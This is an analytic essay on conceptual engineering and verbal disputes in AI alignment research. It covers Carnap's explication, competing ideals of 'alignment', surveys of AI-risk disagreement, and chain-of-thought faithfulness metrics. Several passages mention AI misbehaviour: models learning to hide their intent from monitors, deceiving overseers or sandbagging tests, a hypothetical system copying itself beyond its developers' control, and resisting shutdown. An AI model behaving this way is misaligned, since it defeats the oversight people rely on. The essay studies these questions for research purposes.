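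The two definitions suit different kinds of research. Someone who studies how the solar system formed may care most about which bodies dominate their orbits. A geologist may care more about what a body is like. New Horizons photographed mountains of water ice and flowing nitrogen glaciers on Pluto in 2015, so for a geologist it makes sense to group Pluto with Mars instead of with small, lumpy asteroids. The 2006 definition applies only to bodies that orbit the Sun, so it leaves out the thousands of planets astronomers have found around other stars. In 2024 Jean-Luc Margot and two colleagues proposed a version based on measurable quantities such as mass, which would cover those planets too.

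### Conditions that favoured resolution

Four cases can't establish a general rule, but in these, exact definitions made progress much faster. ProPublica and Northpointe were both arguing about simple proportions in public data, so outsiders could work out how the proportions were related within months. Leibniz and the Cartesians had no agreed concept of mass, and part of their dispute depended on experiments that nobody knew how to do. But exact definitions don't help people who haven't heard of them, so researchers had to rediscover the conflict that Darlington had proved in 1971.

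Disputes also ended more easily when nobody had to choose between definitions. A physicist can use both momentum and kinetic energy, even in the same calculation. But the argument about COMPAS continued after everyone could see that "fair" had two meanings, because a court can't give defendants a score that is fair in every sense. Deciding whether a burrito is a sandwich for tax purposes also requires a choice, though much less depends on it.

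Separate names made the old confusion less likely to return. Statisticians now say "predictive parity" for Northpointe's kind of fairness and "error rate balance" for ProPublica's, and specialists who use those terms are unlikely to contradict each other by accident. Biologists, however, still call all three versions "Hamilton's rule" and use the same letters for different quantities.

The vote on planets was quick because astronomers agreed about the facts and most people were willing to let the International Astronomical Union decide. It did less to persuade scientists who needed the word for a different purpose. Alignment researchers couldn't easily settle a definition by vote, because no organisation has the authority to define "corrigible" or "inner alignment". When jbkjr and Langosco asked the field to agree on a vocabulary in 2021, other researchers were free to ignore them, and new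 definitions kept appearing.

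## Choosing between competing definitions

Once Ruth and Omar realise that they mean different things by "safe", the company still has to decide what the word will mean on the cleaning robot's box. Alignment researchers face the same choice when they find they have been arguing about a word. Assessing and improving the concepts people use is called *conceptual engineering*. Philosophers disagree about how to do it, and about whether redefining a word can ever answer the question people were originally using it to ask.

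### Carnap's explication

In the 1940s the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a method he called *explication*, replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one for some theoretical purpose. *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (Brun, 2015) divides the method into two steps. The first is to clarify the old concept by choosing one use of the word and describing cases where it clearly does or doesn't apply. The second is to write explicit rules for the new concept. Carnap's standard example was "fish". The everyday concept included whales and suited fishmongers, but biologists replaced it with something like "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate", which excludes whales.

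Carnap gave four criteria for judging the new concept:

- *Similarity*: people can use it in place of the old concept where it matters, although it may apply to somewhat different things.
- *Exactness*: its rules are clearer than those of the old concept.
- *Fruitfulness*: people can use it to state general laws or to connect the subject with established theories.
- *Simplicity*: its definition and the laws that contain it are simple. Carnap used this criterion only to choose between concepts that did well on the other three.

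All four are matters of degree, and they can conflict. Excluding whales made "fish" less similar to the everyday concept but more fruitful for biology. More exactness isn't always better, and Carnap accepted that some psychological concepts might have no adequate numerical version.

Carnap didn't think a concept had one correct replacement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement on Carnap gives the example of "confirm", which scientists use in two ways. Evidence E *absolutely* confirms a hypothesis H if P(H | E), the probability of H given E, is above some threshold. It *incrementally* confirms H if P(H | E) is greater than P(H), the probability of H beforehand. Suppose a test result raises the probability that a model is deceptive from 1% to 10%. The result incrementally confirms that the model is deceptive, but doesn't absolutely confirm it if the threshold is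 50%. With the same threshold, a result that lowered the probability from 95% to 90% would absolutely confirm that the model is deceptive, but wouldn't incrementally confirm it.

The philosopher Carl Hempel had shown that several plausible assumptions about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap found that some of these assumptions were about absolute confirmation and others about incremental confirmation, so nobody had to accept the absurd conclusion. He admitted confusing the two himself in parts of the first edition of his book on probability.

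### What the concept is for

To apply Carnap's criteria, we need to know what the new concept is for. Haslanger (2000), in *Gender and Race*, distinguishes three ways to understand a question such as "What is knowledge?" We might be asking what our concept of knowledge is, or what kind of thing, if any, the word picks out. We might also be asking why we need such a concept and which one would best serve that purpose. Haslanger takes this third approach to gender and race to work out "how we might usefully revise what we mean", because she wants concepts that will help people identify and fight injustice.

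The same three projects are possible for "alignment". A researcher could survey what people mean by it, study what the systems they call aligned have in common, or ask which concept would serve a given purpose. Someone deciding whether to let an AI system run a power grid without supervision needs a concept that covers how the system would behave when nobody was checking. Someone choosing a system to transcribe interviews mostly needs to know how many mistakes it makes. There is no reason to expect one concept to serve both equally well.

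### Negotiating over a word

Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, argue that disputes about how to use a word, called metalinguistic negotiations, are very common, and that people may not realise they are having one. In one of their examples, Oscar and Callie taste the chili they are cooking, and Oscar says it is spicy while Callie says it isn't. They agree about how it tastes, but if they agree to call it "spicy", they probably won't add more spice. Another example is a sports radio debate about whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the century's greatest athletes. Everyone knew how fast the horse was and which races it had won.

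Plunkett and Sundell suggest that in such cases each person says something true in their own sense of the word and also recommends that sense to the other. Oscar thinks the cooks should use "spicy" in a way that covers this chili, and Callie thinks they shouldn't. They can't both be right about that, so they have a real disagreement even though they mean different things by "spicy".

Such a negotiation can matter a great deal when a law contains the word. The United Nations has defined torture as inflicting severe physical or mental suffering to obtain information or to punish. The US Justice Department once restricted it to pain as severe as that accompanying death, organ failure or permanent loss of a significant body function. Two officials could agree about everything that happens during waterboarding and still disagree about whether it is torture. They could distinguish torture₁ from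 torture₂, but a court would still have to decide which one the law prohibits.

Marques argues in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that people can have a genuine dispute about values without negotiating over a word, and vice versa. For example, the two officials could stop using the word "torture" and still disagree about whether interrogators should be allowed to waterboard prisoners. Plunkett and Sundell can accept this, since they distinguish what a dispute is about from people's reasons for having it. The officials should discuss those reasons directly, because agreeing on a definition might not change either one's mind about waterboarding.

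### Does a new definition change the subject?

P. F. Strawson objected that to replace a concept with a more exact one "is not to solve the typical philosophical problem, but to change the subject". Suppose a government minister is worried that a new AI system might escape human control, so she asks its developer whether it is aligned. The developer defines "aligned" as following at least 95% of instructions, finds that the system follows 98%, and tells her that it is aligned. The answer is true under the new definition, but the minister still doesn't know whether the system might escape. McPherson and Plunkett (2024) point out that Strawson's worry applies to any proposal to give an existing word a new meaning.

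Carnap replied that many philosophical problems exist only because ordinary language is vague, so nothing is lost if they disappear when people speak more precisely. That describes Hempel's puzzle about confirmation well, but it doesn't help the developer, since the minister's worry was already clear enough. Haslanger answers that people may keep the old word if its central functions stay the same, for example if it still helps explain the main things they used it to describe. She adds a political condition, that the goals behind the change and its likely effects must be acceptable. The developer's definition fails the first condition, because the minister wanted the word to identify systems that wouldn't escape.

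The philosopher Herman Cappelen doesn't think a word's function can explain why its topic stays the same, because the function may be what people want to change. In *Conceptual Engineering, Topics, Metasemantics, and Lack of Control*, he argues that a topic persists through a history of connected uses, much as a society persists although no part of it stays the same. Whether two people are discussing the same topic also depends partly on their conversation and on the interests of whoever is interpreting them. On this view, people who apply the word "family" to different groups can still be disagreeing about families.

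In *Changing the Subject*, Sundell (2020) accepts that this answers Strawson's objection if we go by ordinary judgments about whether people are on the same topic, but not if the objection has a more theoretical basis. If two people apply "family" to different things, one can truly say that families have some feature while the other truly says they don't. Cappelen replies that most people care about the topic, not such differences in content. But someone diagnosing a verbal dispute has to care about them. Ruth and Omar are both talking about safety by Cappelen's standard, even though their original dispute was wholly verbal.

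Belleri (2021) suggests that people can begin an inquiry by either ruling out changes of meaning or allowing them. The minister's question belongs to the first kind of inquiry, while researchers looking for a useful measure of good behaviour may be engaged in the second. Researchers who redefine a word can avoid Strawson's objection by going back to the original question and answering it without the word. The developer would then have to tell the minister what tests, if any, it had done to find out whether the system would try to escape.

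### How "alignment" acquired its meanings

According to *Position*, a paper by Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) for the machine learning conference ICML, the phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016. The people who used it were mainly worried about highly advanced future systems. Many had previously talked about "Friendly AI", a term associated with Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

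Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, recalls that MIRI coordinated with the computer scientist Stuart Russell to introduce "alignment" as a more neutral name for "Friendly AI research". MIRI had always used the older name for the whole technical problem of making powerful systems safe and getting them to do what people want, but it sounded as if the only problem was how to give an AI good values. Russell, and later Paul Christiano, had a different idea of what "alignment" should mean, and encouraged people to use it for an AI system's goals or intentions. Bensinger says MIRI failed to coordinate with Russell on the term's meaning, which left the field with inconsistent definitions. Russell and Christiano might describe these events differently.

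The two usages can still cause arguments. Bensinger uses "alignment research" to mean AI research that makes it possible to do ambitious things safely with a capable system. He would include research on limiting the abilities of an AI that wants to kill everyone, so that it can't find a way to and has to work with people instead. Another commenter objected that "aligned" is a natural word for an AI that has good intentions, which this one clearly lacks. This AI is a separating case for the two definitions because Bensinger and his critic can agree about everything it wants and can do.

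People also began applying the word "alignment" to ordinary products. In 2022, InstructGPT's developers wrote that language models can give untruthful, toxic or unhelpful answers, and concluded that such models "are not aligned with their users". Some people used "alignment" to mean getting an AI to do whatever its makers intend, and others used it to mean giving the AI good goals. Twitter users split fairly evenly between the two meanings in a poll.

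### Three ideals of alignment

Jha and colleagues ask two questions about any definition of alignment: what has to be aligned, and with what? They identify three main ideals, which answer these questions differently.

| Ideal | What has to be aligned | With what |
|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour that developers can measure | The developers' intentions |
| Social judiciousness | AI systems in realistic use, including their social context | Some outside standard, such as fairness or truthfulness |
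| Takeover avoidance | What very advanced systems optimise for | Targets that don't lead to a takeover |

For example, an engineer might build a recommendation system to get people to click on as many videos as possible. A system that succeeds at this has task reliability, but it lacks social judiciousness if it also makes people addicted or polarises them.

Jha and colleagues argue that a single change can serve one ideal and harm another. People worried about misinformation would welcome training a language model to hallucinate (make things up) less often, but those worried about a takeover might object unless the developers took specific precautions. A model that understands its situation better could be better at deceiving its overseers or deliberately failing tests. Similarly, training a model not to write down reasoning that looks bad would improve its visible reasoning, but OpenAI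 researchers reported in 2025 that this kind of training can teach a model to hide its intent.

The example about hidden reasoning is more convincing because an experiment supports it. Nobody seems to have measured how much reducing hallucinations helps a model scheme, and Jha and colleagues list this as a question for future research.

Jha and colleagues reply to three objections, one of which is that people who disagree about alignment either have different values or are pursuing parts of a single ideal. They answer that no single ideal could include aims that conflict in practice, and they compare the ideals to "red all over" and "green all over", which nothing can be at once. This reply goes too far. A drug can help a patient's heart and damage their liver, but doctors have a single concept of health that covers both organs. One AI system could also meet all three ideals, even if some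 ways of pursuing one make another harder to achieve.

Their answer about values is better. They infer that, since almost nobody wants an AI takeover, researchers who prefer another ideal must think a takeover is implausible, which is a disagreement about facts. That is probably true of many researchers, though some might think a takeover is possible and still give priority to harms already happening.

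A more modest objection is that the ideals rarely conflict. Jha and colleagues accept that some work serves more than one ideal. Filtering training data, for example, may help with both social judiciousness and takeover avoidance, with little loss of task reliability. But they say they have found no published argument that the ideals generally support each other, and they warn that auditors could easily test for the wrong thing. The last objection is that their claims needed support from surveys or citation data. Jha and colleagues reply that researchers have to distinguish the ideals before they can measure conflicts between them, and that citation patterns can show which researchers ignore each other but not whether their aims conflict.

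Jha and colleagues recommend that researchers state what they are trying to align and with what, and acknowledge when they disagree about methods, such as how much speculation is acceptable. They also ask researchers to distinguish broad social aims from the properties of a model that an experiment can measure. For example, someone studying whether a current model has desirable preferences could call this "preference alignment", so that readers could ask separately whether the results are relevant to takeovers. They suggest that conferences create separate tracks and reviewer groups for different kinds of alignment research, and that researchers explain the differences to policymakers.

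### Scoring two definitions

We can compare two of these definitions using Carnap's criteria. Under task reliability, an AI system is aligned if it does what we want it to do. Under takeover avoidance, it is misaligned if it "optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world". Two imaginary systems show the difference. One often puts invoices in the wrong folder but isn't trying to achieve anything harmful. The other does every task perfectly while waiting for a chance to copy itself to a computer that its developers don't control. Only the first is aligned under takeover avoidance, and only the second is aligned under task reliability when judged on the tasks its developers can check.

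Suppose the purpose is to decide whether to let a system run a power grid without supervision.

| Criterion | Task reliability | Takeover avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Low: a system that behaves well only under supervision could pass | High: it covers the danger that people had in mind |
| Exactness | High, once someone specifies the tasks and a pass mark | Low: there is no agreed test for "optimizes" or "undesirable" |
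| Fruitfulness | Medium: it allows comparisons between models, but says little about new situations | Medium: it could support general predictions about deception, but researchers have tested few of them |
| Simplicity | High | Medium |

Task reliability scores higher than takeover avoidance on exactness and simplicity, but simplicity should count only if the definitions are otherwise about equally good. They aren't, because a definition that a treacherous system can satisfy is close to useless for this purpose. Takeover avoidance isn't a good explication yet either, since it is hardly more exact than the everyday idea of a dangerous AI. For choosing a system to file invoices, task reliability would clearly be the better definition. The scores are rough judgments, and Carnap gave no formula for combining them.

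Researchers could keep the purpose of takeover avoidance but replace its vague terms with narrower, testable properties. Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking is a good model because it was exact enough to use in an experiment, which found a change during training. It covers only one possible danger, so anyone deciding about the power grid would need several such definitions.

### LeCun and Hassabis on "general intelligence"

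In December 2025, Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued publicly about another contested term, "general intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports LeCun's claim on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. He said people use the term for human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised. Hassabis replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. LeCun answered that their disagreement was largely a matter of vocabulary.

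The subscript gambit suggests that he was right about the human brain. A system is general₁ if it could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. It is general₂ if it does well at nearly every kind of task with the time and memory it actually has. Hassabis argued that brains are approximately general₁, and conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. LeCun argued that brains aren't general₂. For example, he said people play chess badly because they don't have enough memory to search through many possible moves. Hassabis replied that it was amazing that people could invent chess in the first place, which is compatible with LeCun's point.

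They were also negotiating over the word. LeCun had already told an audience in Paris that Meta preferred the term "advanced machine intelligence", because human intelligence is too specialised for "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to be a good name. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes his explanation.

But LeCun and Hassabis also disagreed about the future of AI, and changing the vocabulary doesn't resolve that. On the same podcast, LeCun called people who expected AGI within a year or two "completely delusional" and said that language models wouldn't lead to it. Fortune (2026) reported that Hassabis gave a 50% chance of AGI within the decade, though not from models exactly like those of the time, and thought it might take one or two more breakthroughs. They were closer than their tone suggested, because both thought that existing methods weren't enough, but they still seemed to differ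 about how much was missing.

To find out, someone could avoid the words "AGI" and "general" and ask each of them when an AI system will be able to learn an unfamiliar office job as quickly as a person. The description has to stay fixed because people's standards change. The Decoder reported that Oriol Vinyals, a leader of Google's Gemini project, said he would probably have called the latest models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier.

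### One definition, several or none

Researchers who want to end the confusion over "alignment" could adopt one standard definition, use qualified terms or abandon the word.

Nobody has the authority to impose a single definition of "AI alignment", though one would be convenient. Cappelen argues more generally that people have little control over what words mean, because meaning depends on history and on billions of uses by other speakers. Bensinger has basically given up on a uniform definition. Even an agreed definition wouldn't suit every purpose, as the power grid and invoice examples show. Writers can still define "aligned" for a single paper or contract, and readers can hold them to it.

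Qualified terms are more practical. Bensinger distinguishes "intent alignment" from "outcome alignment" when the difference matters. The hypothetical AI that wants to kill everyone but can't is misaligned only in the intent sense. Carey and Everitt similarly replaced "corrigible" with several exact properties. But a qualifier doesn't guarantee a clear meaning. Researchers have defined "intent alignment" in terms of either the objective a model appears to pursue or the one it represents internally, and these can differ. People may also drop the qualifier when they summarise a result. Authors therefore still need to write out the definition at least once.

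Abandoning the word "alignment" would remove its associations. "Aligned" can sound like a sophisticated way of saying "good", even when it means only that a system obeys its owner. One proposal is to replace it with "aimability", for getting an AI to do what its makers intend, and "goalcraft", for deciding which goals would be best. Khlaaf would also welcome a clearer separation between meeting a specification and being safe, because she thinks misused safety terms give people a false sense of security. But researchers would still have to understand old papers that use the word. A new term may not stay clear, either. MIRI previously gave up "Friendly AI", partly because it was misleading, and the replacement soon had several meanings.

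The best policy is probably to keep "alignment" as a loose name for the field and use qualified, defined terms for claims about particular systems. That wouldn't be enough for legal and funding decisions, where the unqualified word can have consequences. For example, a foundation that offers grants for "alignment research" has to decide whether reducing hallucinations counts. The Decoder reports that the concept of general intelligence has been used to justify billions in investment.

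Jha and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act mentions "alignment with human intent" but doesn't distinguish their three ideals when it discusses audits. An auditor could therefore check a system for demographic bias when the main concern was whether it could copy itself, or the reverse. Lawmakers could avoid this by naming the behaviour they want auditors to test for. They would still have to decide which risks matter most, but they could do so openly instead of leaving each auditor to choose a meaning for "alignment".

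## How much disagreement is verbal, and what it costs

The disputes about coherence, reward-seeking, inner alignment, corrigibility and guarantees are all partly verbal, but they all concern technical terms, so they may not be typical of arguments about AI. The broader argument about whether AI endangers humanity could be mostly about facts. Researchers have studied it by bringing opponents together, surveying experts and analysing public statements. None of them set out to count verbal disputes, but their results suggest roughly how much of the argument could be verbal.

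### Opponents who shared a definition

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an *adversarial collaboration* that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics, who had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1%. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. The other eleven participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who were concerned about AI, many of them recommended by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

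Everyone forecast the same event, an "existential catastrophe." This meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with world output below $1 trillion a year or fewer than a million people alive.

| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI cause an existential catastrophe by 2100? (first forecast) | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same question at the end of the project | 0.12% | 20% |
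| Will AI kill more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100? | 1% | 32% |
| Will AI outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100? | 90% | 88% |
| Will AI cause extinction, halve the population or make human well-being very low in the next 1,000 years? | 30% | 40% |

Most of the groups' disagreement can't be verbal, because they had in effect written out their definitions before they began and still disagreed by a factor of more than 150. The gap also didn't depend on whether an event with a few survivors counts as an existential catastrophe, since it was still very large for the deaths of 60% of people.

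The last row shows how easily a verbal dispute could arise in a less careful discussion. The two groups nearly agreed about the next thousand years, so their answers to a question like "Is AI a serious danger?" might have depended on which period they had in mind. They might also have had different standards for "serious"; one sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

The participants and researchers also suggested about 250 possible cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change people's forecasts for 2100. The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR, which tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues estimated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to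 about 21.5, or about 5%.

The other 95% isn't necessarily verbal. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising that forecast to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The sceptics' forecasts therefore couldn't be expected to move far. The researchers also didn't ask how people would respond to several surprising answers at once. And the groups expected very different things after 2030. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

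Some verbal differences may have survived in the crux questions. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that, when asked whether an AI would resist being shut down, a worried person might imagine a system defying powerful governments while a sceptic might imagine one that met the criteria only technically, so the two would be forecasting different events. But both groups could summarise each other's main arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain much of the gap. The result may not apply to people who argue without first agreeing on a definition, because this group was small and had weeks of help from moderators.

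### Experts who don't know the terms

Many AI experts have barely heard of the concepts that safety researchers use. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience or training in machine learning. About 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% said they knew it well or fairly well.

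Participants who knew the term better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in their answers. Part of the correlation may exist because worried people read more about safety. Field also asked participants to read a short passage, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, and found little change in their views.

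About half of the experts in Field's survey agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, although most of them didn't know the term for this. People can therefore agree with safety researchers without sharing their vocabulary. The survey doesn't show whether people who know a term mean the same thing by it. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied, so the sample may be unrepresentative.

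Field found that opinions cluster around two views of AI, as a controllable tool and as an uncontrollable agent. This division could be partly verbal. In the survey, 37% agreed that future AIs "will be tools without their own goals or drives", but two experts who expected the same behaviour might answer differently if they disagreed about what counts as a goal. A future survey could test this by describing a program that copies itself to another computer to finish a task, then asking experts both what the program will do next and whether it has goals.

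### Arguments on a podcast

In *Why They Disagree* (2025, revised September 2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong tried to classify disagreements about AI directly. They used language models to extract arguments from nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. They then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones on the same topic, kept the pairs whose conclusions conflicted, and looked for the premises responsible. They call a conflict between premises a *root* if resolving another such conflict wouldn't make it disappear.

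| | Extinction and similar risks | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs whose conclusions conflicted | 82.0% | 36.9% | 25.7% |
| Roots about causes | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| Roots about forecasts | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Roots about past or present facts | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Roots about values | 11.1% | 6.7% | 29.6% |
| Roots about definitions | 4.0% | 0.2% | 10.4% |

The 4% figure for extinction probably understates the verbal part. Before looking for the roots of disagreement, Koçak and colleagues removed every pair whose conclusions one person could consistently hold, and those are the pairs whose disagreement is most likely to be verbal. Speakers also left about 40% of their definitions unstated, and a language model can only guess what they meant because it can't ask them. Two doctoral students checked a sample of the extracted arguments and accepted nearly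 all of them, but they didn't check how the models had classified the disagreements.

One of the paper's examples shows how this method can miss a verbal element. Yann LeCun argues that catastrophic risks from AI are manageable because developers will build AI gradually and add safeguards as they go. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. The language models classified the conflict as one about causes, namely whether gradual safeguards are enough. But someone could accept both conclusions, just as an engineer can think a bridge is safe without being able to prove it will never fall. Yampolskiy may mean something much more demanding by "controllable" than LeCun does.

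Yampolskiy and LeCun would still disagree about the risk from AI, whichever definition of "controllable" they agreed on. According to Field, Yampolskiy has put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and LeCun has put it below 1%.

These studies don't show exactly how much disagreement is verbal, but they suggest that definitions explain little of the difference between people who expect a catastrophe and people who don't. Definitions probably matter more in technical research, where the truth of a claim may depend on a detail such as the set of policies. Even a small amount of verbal disagreement can do harm if it stops researchers from comparing their results or noticing their mistakes.

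### Results that can't be compared

The best evidence that verbal disagreements do harm comes from research on *chain of thought*, the reasoning a language model writes before it answers. Developers would like to monitor this text for signs of bad intentions, but monitoring works only if the text is *faithful*, meaning roughly that it reflects what led to the answer.

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same reasoning in three ways. He gave 12 models 498 questions with hints that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor had suggested it. He kept the 10,276 cases in which a model changed its answer to match the hint, and counted the reasoning as faithful if it acknowledged the hint. The first method searched for phrases like "the professor suggested". The second added a panel of three language models to judge the cases the search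 had missed. The third used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning treated the hint as a reason for the answer.

| Cases | Phrase search | Phrase search and panel | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Hints that appealed to someone's opinion | 96.8% | 97.3% | 53.9% |

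Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models for faithfulness under the panel method but seventh according to Sonnet. OLMo-3.1-32B ranked ninth under the panel method and third according to Sonnet. Two researchers using different methods could therefore read the same text and recommend different models for a task that needs monitoring.

Using subscripts to separate two senses of "faithful" (the subscript gambit) explains much of the difference between the panel method and Sonnet. Reasoning is faithful₁ if it mentions the hint, and faithful₂ if it presents the hint as a reason for the answer. If a model writes that a professor suggested B, works through the problem as if it were ignoring the professor, and ends up at B, its reasoning is faithful₁ but not faithful₂. For hints that appealed to someone's opinion, the panel method counted as faithful 883 cases that Sonnet rejected, while the reverse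 happened only twice. Random mistakes would be very unlikely to produce such a lopsided result.

But the methods also differ in how well they detect what they look for. The phrase search and the panel method differ by about 8 points overall, partly because a list of phrases can't cover every way of mentioning a hint. A better test of the effect of definitions would give one judge the same reasoning twice and change only the definition.

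Two methods can also produce similar averages while disagreeing about individual cases. For hints about how an automated grader would score the answer, the panel method and Sonnet gave rates of 80.6% and 77.7%, but they disagreed about 543 of the 2,829 cases (19%). The rates were close because the disagreements in each direction mostly cancelled out.

Young points out that an earlier study by Chen and colleagues reported 39% for DeepSeek-R1. That study used different prompts, a different version of the model and a different judge, so nobody can tell from the published percentages how much of the gap is due to the definition. The same problem could affect research on deception, where the same program can be classified differently under behavioural and mechanistic definitions.

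### Errors that nobody corrects

A word with two meanings can also hide a mistake. If one paper proves a claim in a narrow sense and another relies on it in a broad sense, a reader who checks the proof will find no error. Thornley complains that people making coherence arguments had for years cited real theorems in support of a claim that none of those theorems states.

The evidence for this kind of harm is mostly individual cases. For example, *Correlated Proxies* restated a theorem without its set of policies, and Turner thinks he lost hours to words like "reward". Nobody seems to have counted how often this happens. A first step could be to check how many of the papers that cite the best-known theorems in AI safety leave out a necessary condition.

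### Research communities that stay apart

AI safety and AI ethics researchers both talk about "alignment", but often mean different things by it. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often the two groups work together. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers about safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same category. Only 16.9% of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author were connected by a chain of five or fewer collaborations, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random.

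The gap between the safety and ethics communities is real but smaller than some of the study's other figures suggest. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest routes between the two communities, compared with 86.4% when the community labels are shuffled. A few prolific authors would therefore lie on most of these routes even if the division between safety and ethics meant nothing.

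The study also can't show that the two communities ignore each other's work, because Roytburg and Miller counted joint papers, not citations. They acknowledge that people can influence each other without coauthoring papers.

It also does not show that different definitions keep the communities apart. Researchers usually write papers with people they work with, and the two fields have different funders, conferences and methods. Roytburg and Miller themselves think the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. Some ethicists also object that work on extinction takes money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming, which is a disagreement about priorities. The separation might even have caused the different definitions, since people who rarely talk to each other have little reason to use words the same way.

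The way the researchers classified papers makes this question harder to answer. They called a paper "pure safety" if all its matching keywords came from a list of safety terms, which included "corrigibility", and "pure ethics" if they all came from the ethics list, so vocabulary is part of how they defined the two groups. They note that ethicists who study "transparency" and safety researchers who study "interpretability" are both trying to understand opaque models, but the choice of word can help put their papers in different categories. To test whether terminology matters, someone could group papers by the problem they study, then check whether authors who use different terms for it cite each other less.

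### Confused policy

Roytburg and Miller argue that this division has spread to policy. They say that international reports on AI safety have largely neglected bias and fairness, while UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics don't deal with long-term catastrophic risks. But they didn't measure this, and the documents' limited scope may be deliberate.

Some evidence suggests that experts consider unclear language a practical problem. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues interviewed senior specialists, then held a workshop where 14 people from industry, government and civil society scored possible priorities for protecting AI systems and defending against attacks that use them. Seven more experts rated how difficult each priority would be. The researchers calculated cost-effectiveness from importance, difficulty and how much people were already doing. A standard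 taxonomy of terms ranked ninth for cost-effectiveness but wasn't among the ten most important priorities. The experts apparently thought agreeing on terms was worth doing mainly because it would be fairly easy.

This ranking is a small group's judgment about AI security, not alignment, and it doesn't show that confusion has caused any particular harm. "Security" has changed its meaning too. According to Gekker and colleagues, it used to mean mainly protecting models from misleading inputs and corrupted data, and now also covers theft of models, cyberattacks that use AI, and the control of AI agents. Some of the researchers work for companies that sell security services, but those companies would probably gain more from the paper's auditing proposals than from a list of definitions.

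Suppose a regulator required a model's reasoning to be faithful in at least 90% of cases like those in Young's study. DeepSeek-R1 would pass under the panel method, with 94.8%, but fail under Sonnet's, with 74.8%. A developer could choose the method its model passes without breaking the rule or saying anything false. The regulator could prevent this by specifying the method. It could also ask companies to say what they want to align, and with what, as Jha and colleagues ask authors to do.

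### Reasons to keep several definitions

Researchers need not rush to agree on one definition. An early standard might be a bad one, especially if people choose it for its low cost. Young's phrase search is free and gives instant results, while using Sonnet to judge all the cases cost $48.99. That is not much for a research project, but a company that monitored millions of conversations might prefer the free method. If it became the standard, developers could get a perfect score by training models to mention every hint, even if the rest of the reasoning had nothing to do with how the models reached their answers.

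A standard can also exclude cases that nobody had thought of. If everyone had kept to the 2019 definition of inner alignment, which applies only to models that search, they would have had no agreed name for what happened in CoinRun. Researchers were free to introduce "goal misgeneralisation", which turned out to be more useful for experiments.

Different definitions can also reveal different failures. Sonnet was stricter than the panel method overall, but when the hint was hidden in a question's metadata, Sonnet accepted 297 cases that the panel method rejected and rejected 151 that the panel method accepted. A developer who used both could examine all 448 cases to find out why the results differed. Similarly, a robot that drops the baby when it shuts down would pass a test of obedience alone.

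These are good reasons to keep several formalisms, but not to give them all the same name. Young recommends that researchers report the range of results from several methods. That is better than reporting one figure, but a range of 69.7% to 82.6% looks like uncertainty about a single quantity. If the methods measure different things, it would be clearer to report separately how often a model mentioned the hint and how often it openly relied on it.

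Looking for verbal disputes is also risky, because people can use the diagnosis to dismiss an argument they don't want to have. One pair that Koçak and colleagues examined is Eugenia Kuyda, who thinks AI companions can reduce loneliness, and Andrew Huberman, who worries about them because he thinks real human contact is better. Huberman doesn't dispute her evidence that people feel less lonely. Someone could dismiss their disagreement by saying they just mean different things by "connection", but if they stopped using that word, they could still disagree about whether a lonely person who talks to a machine every evening is missing something important.

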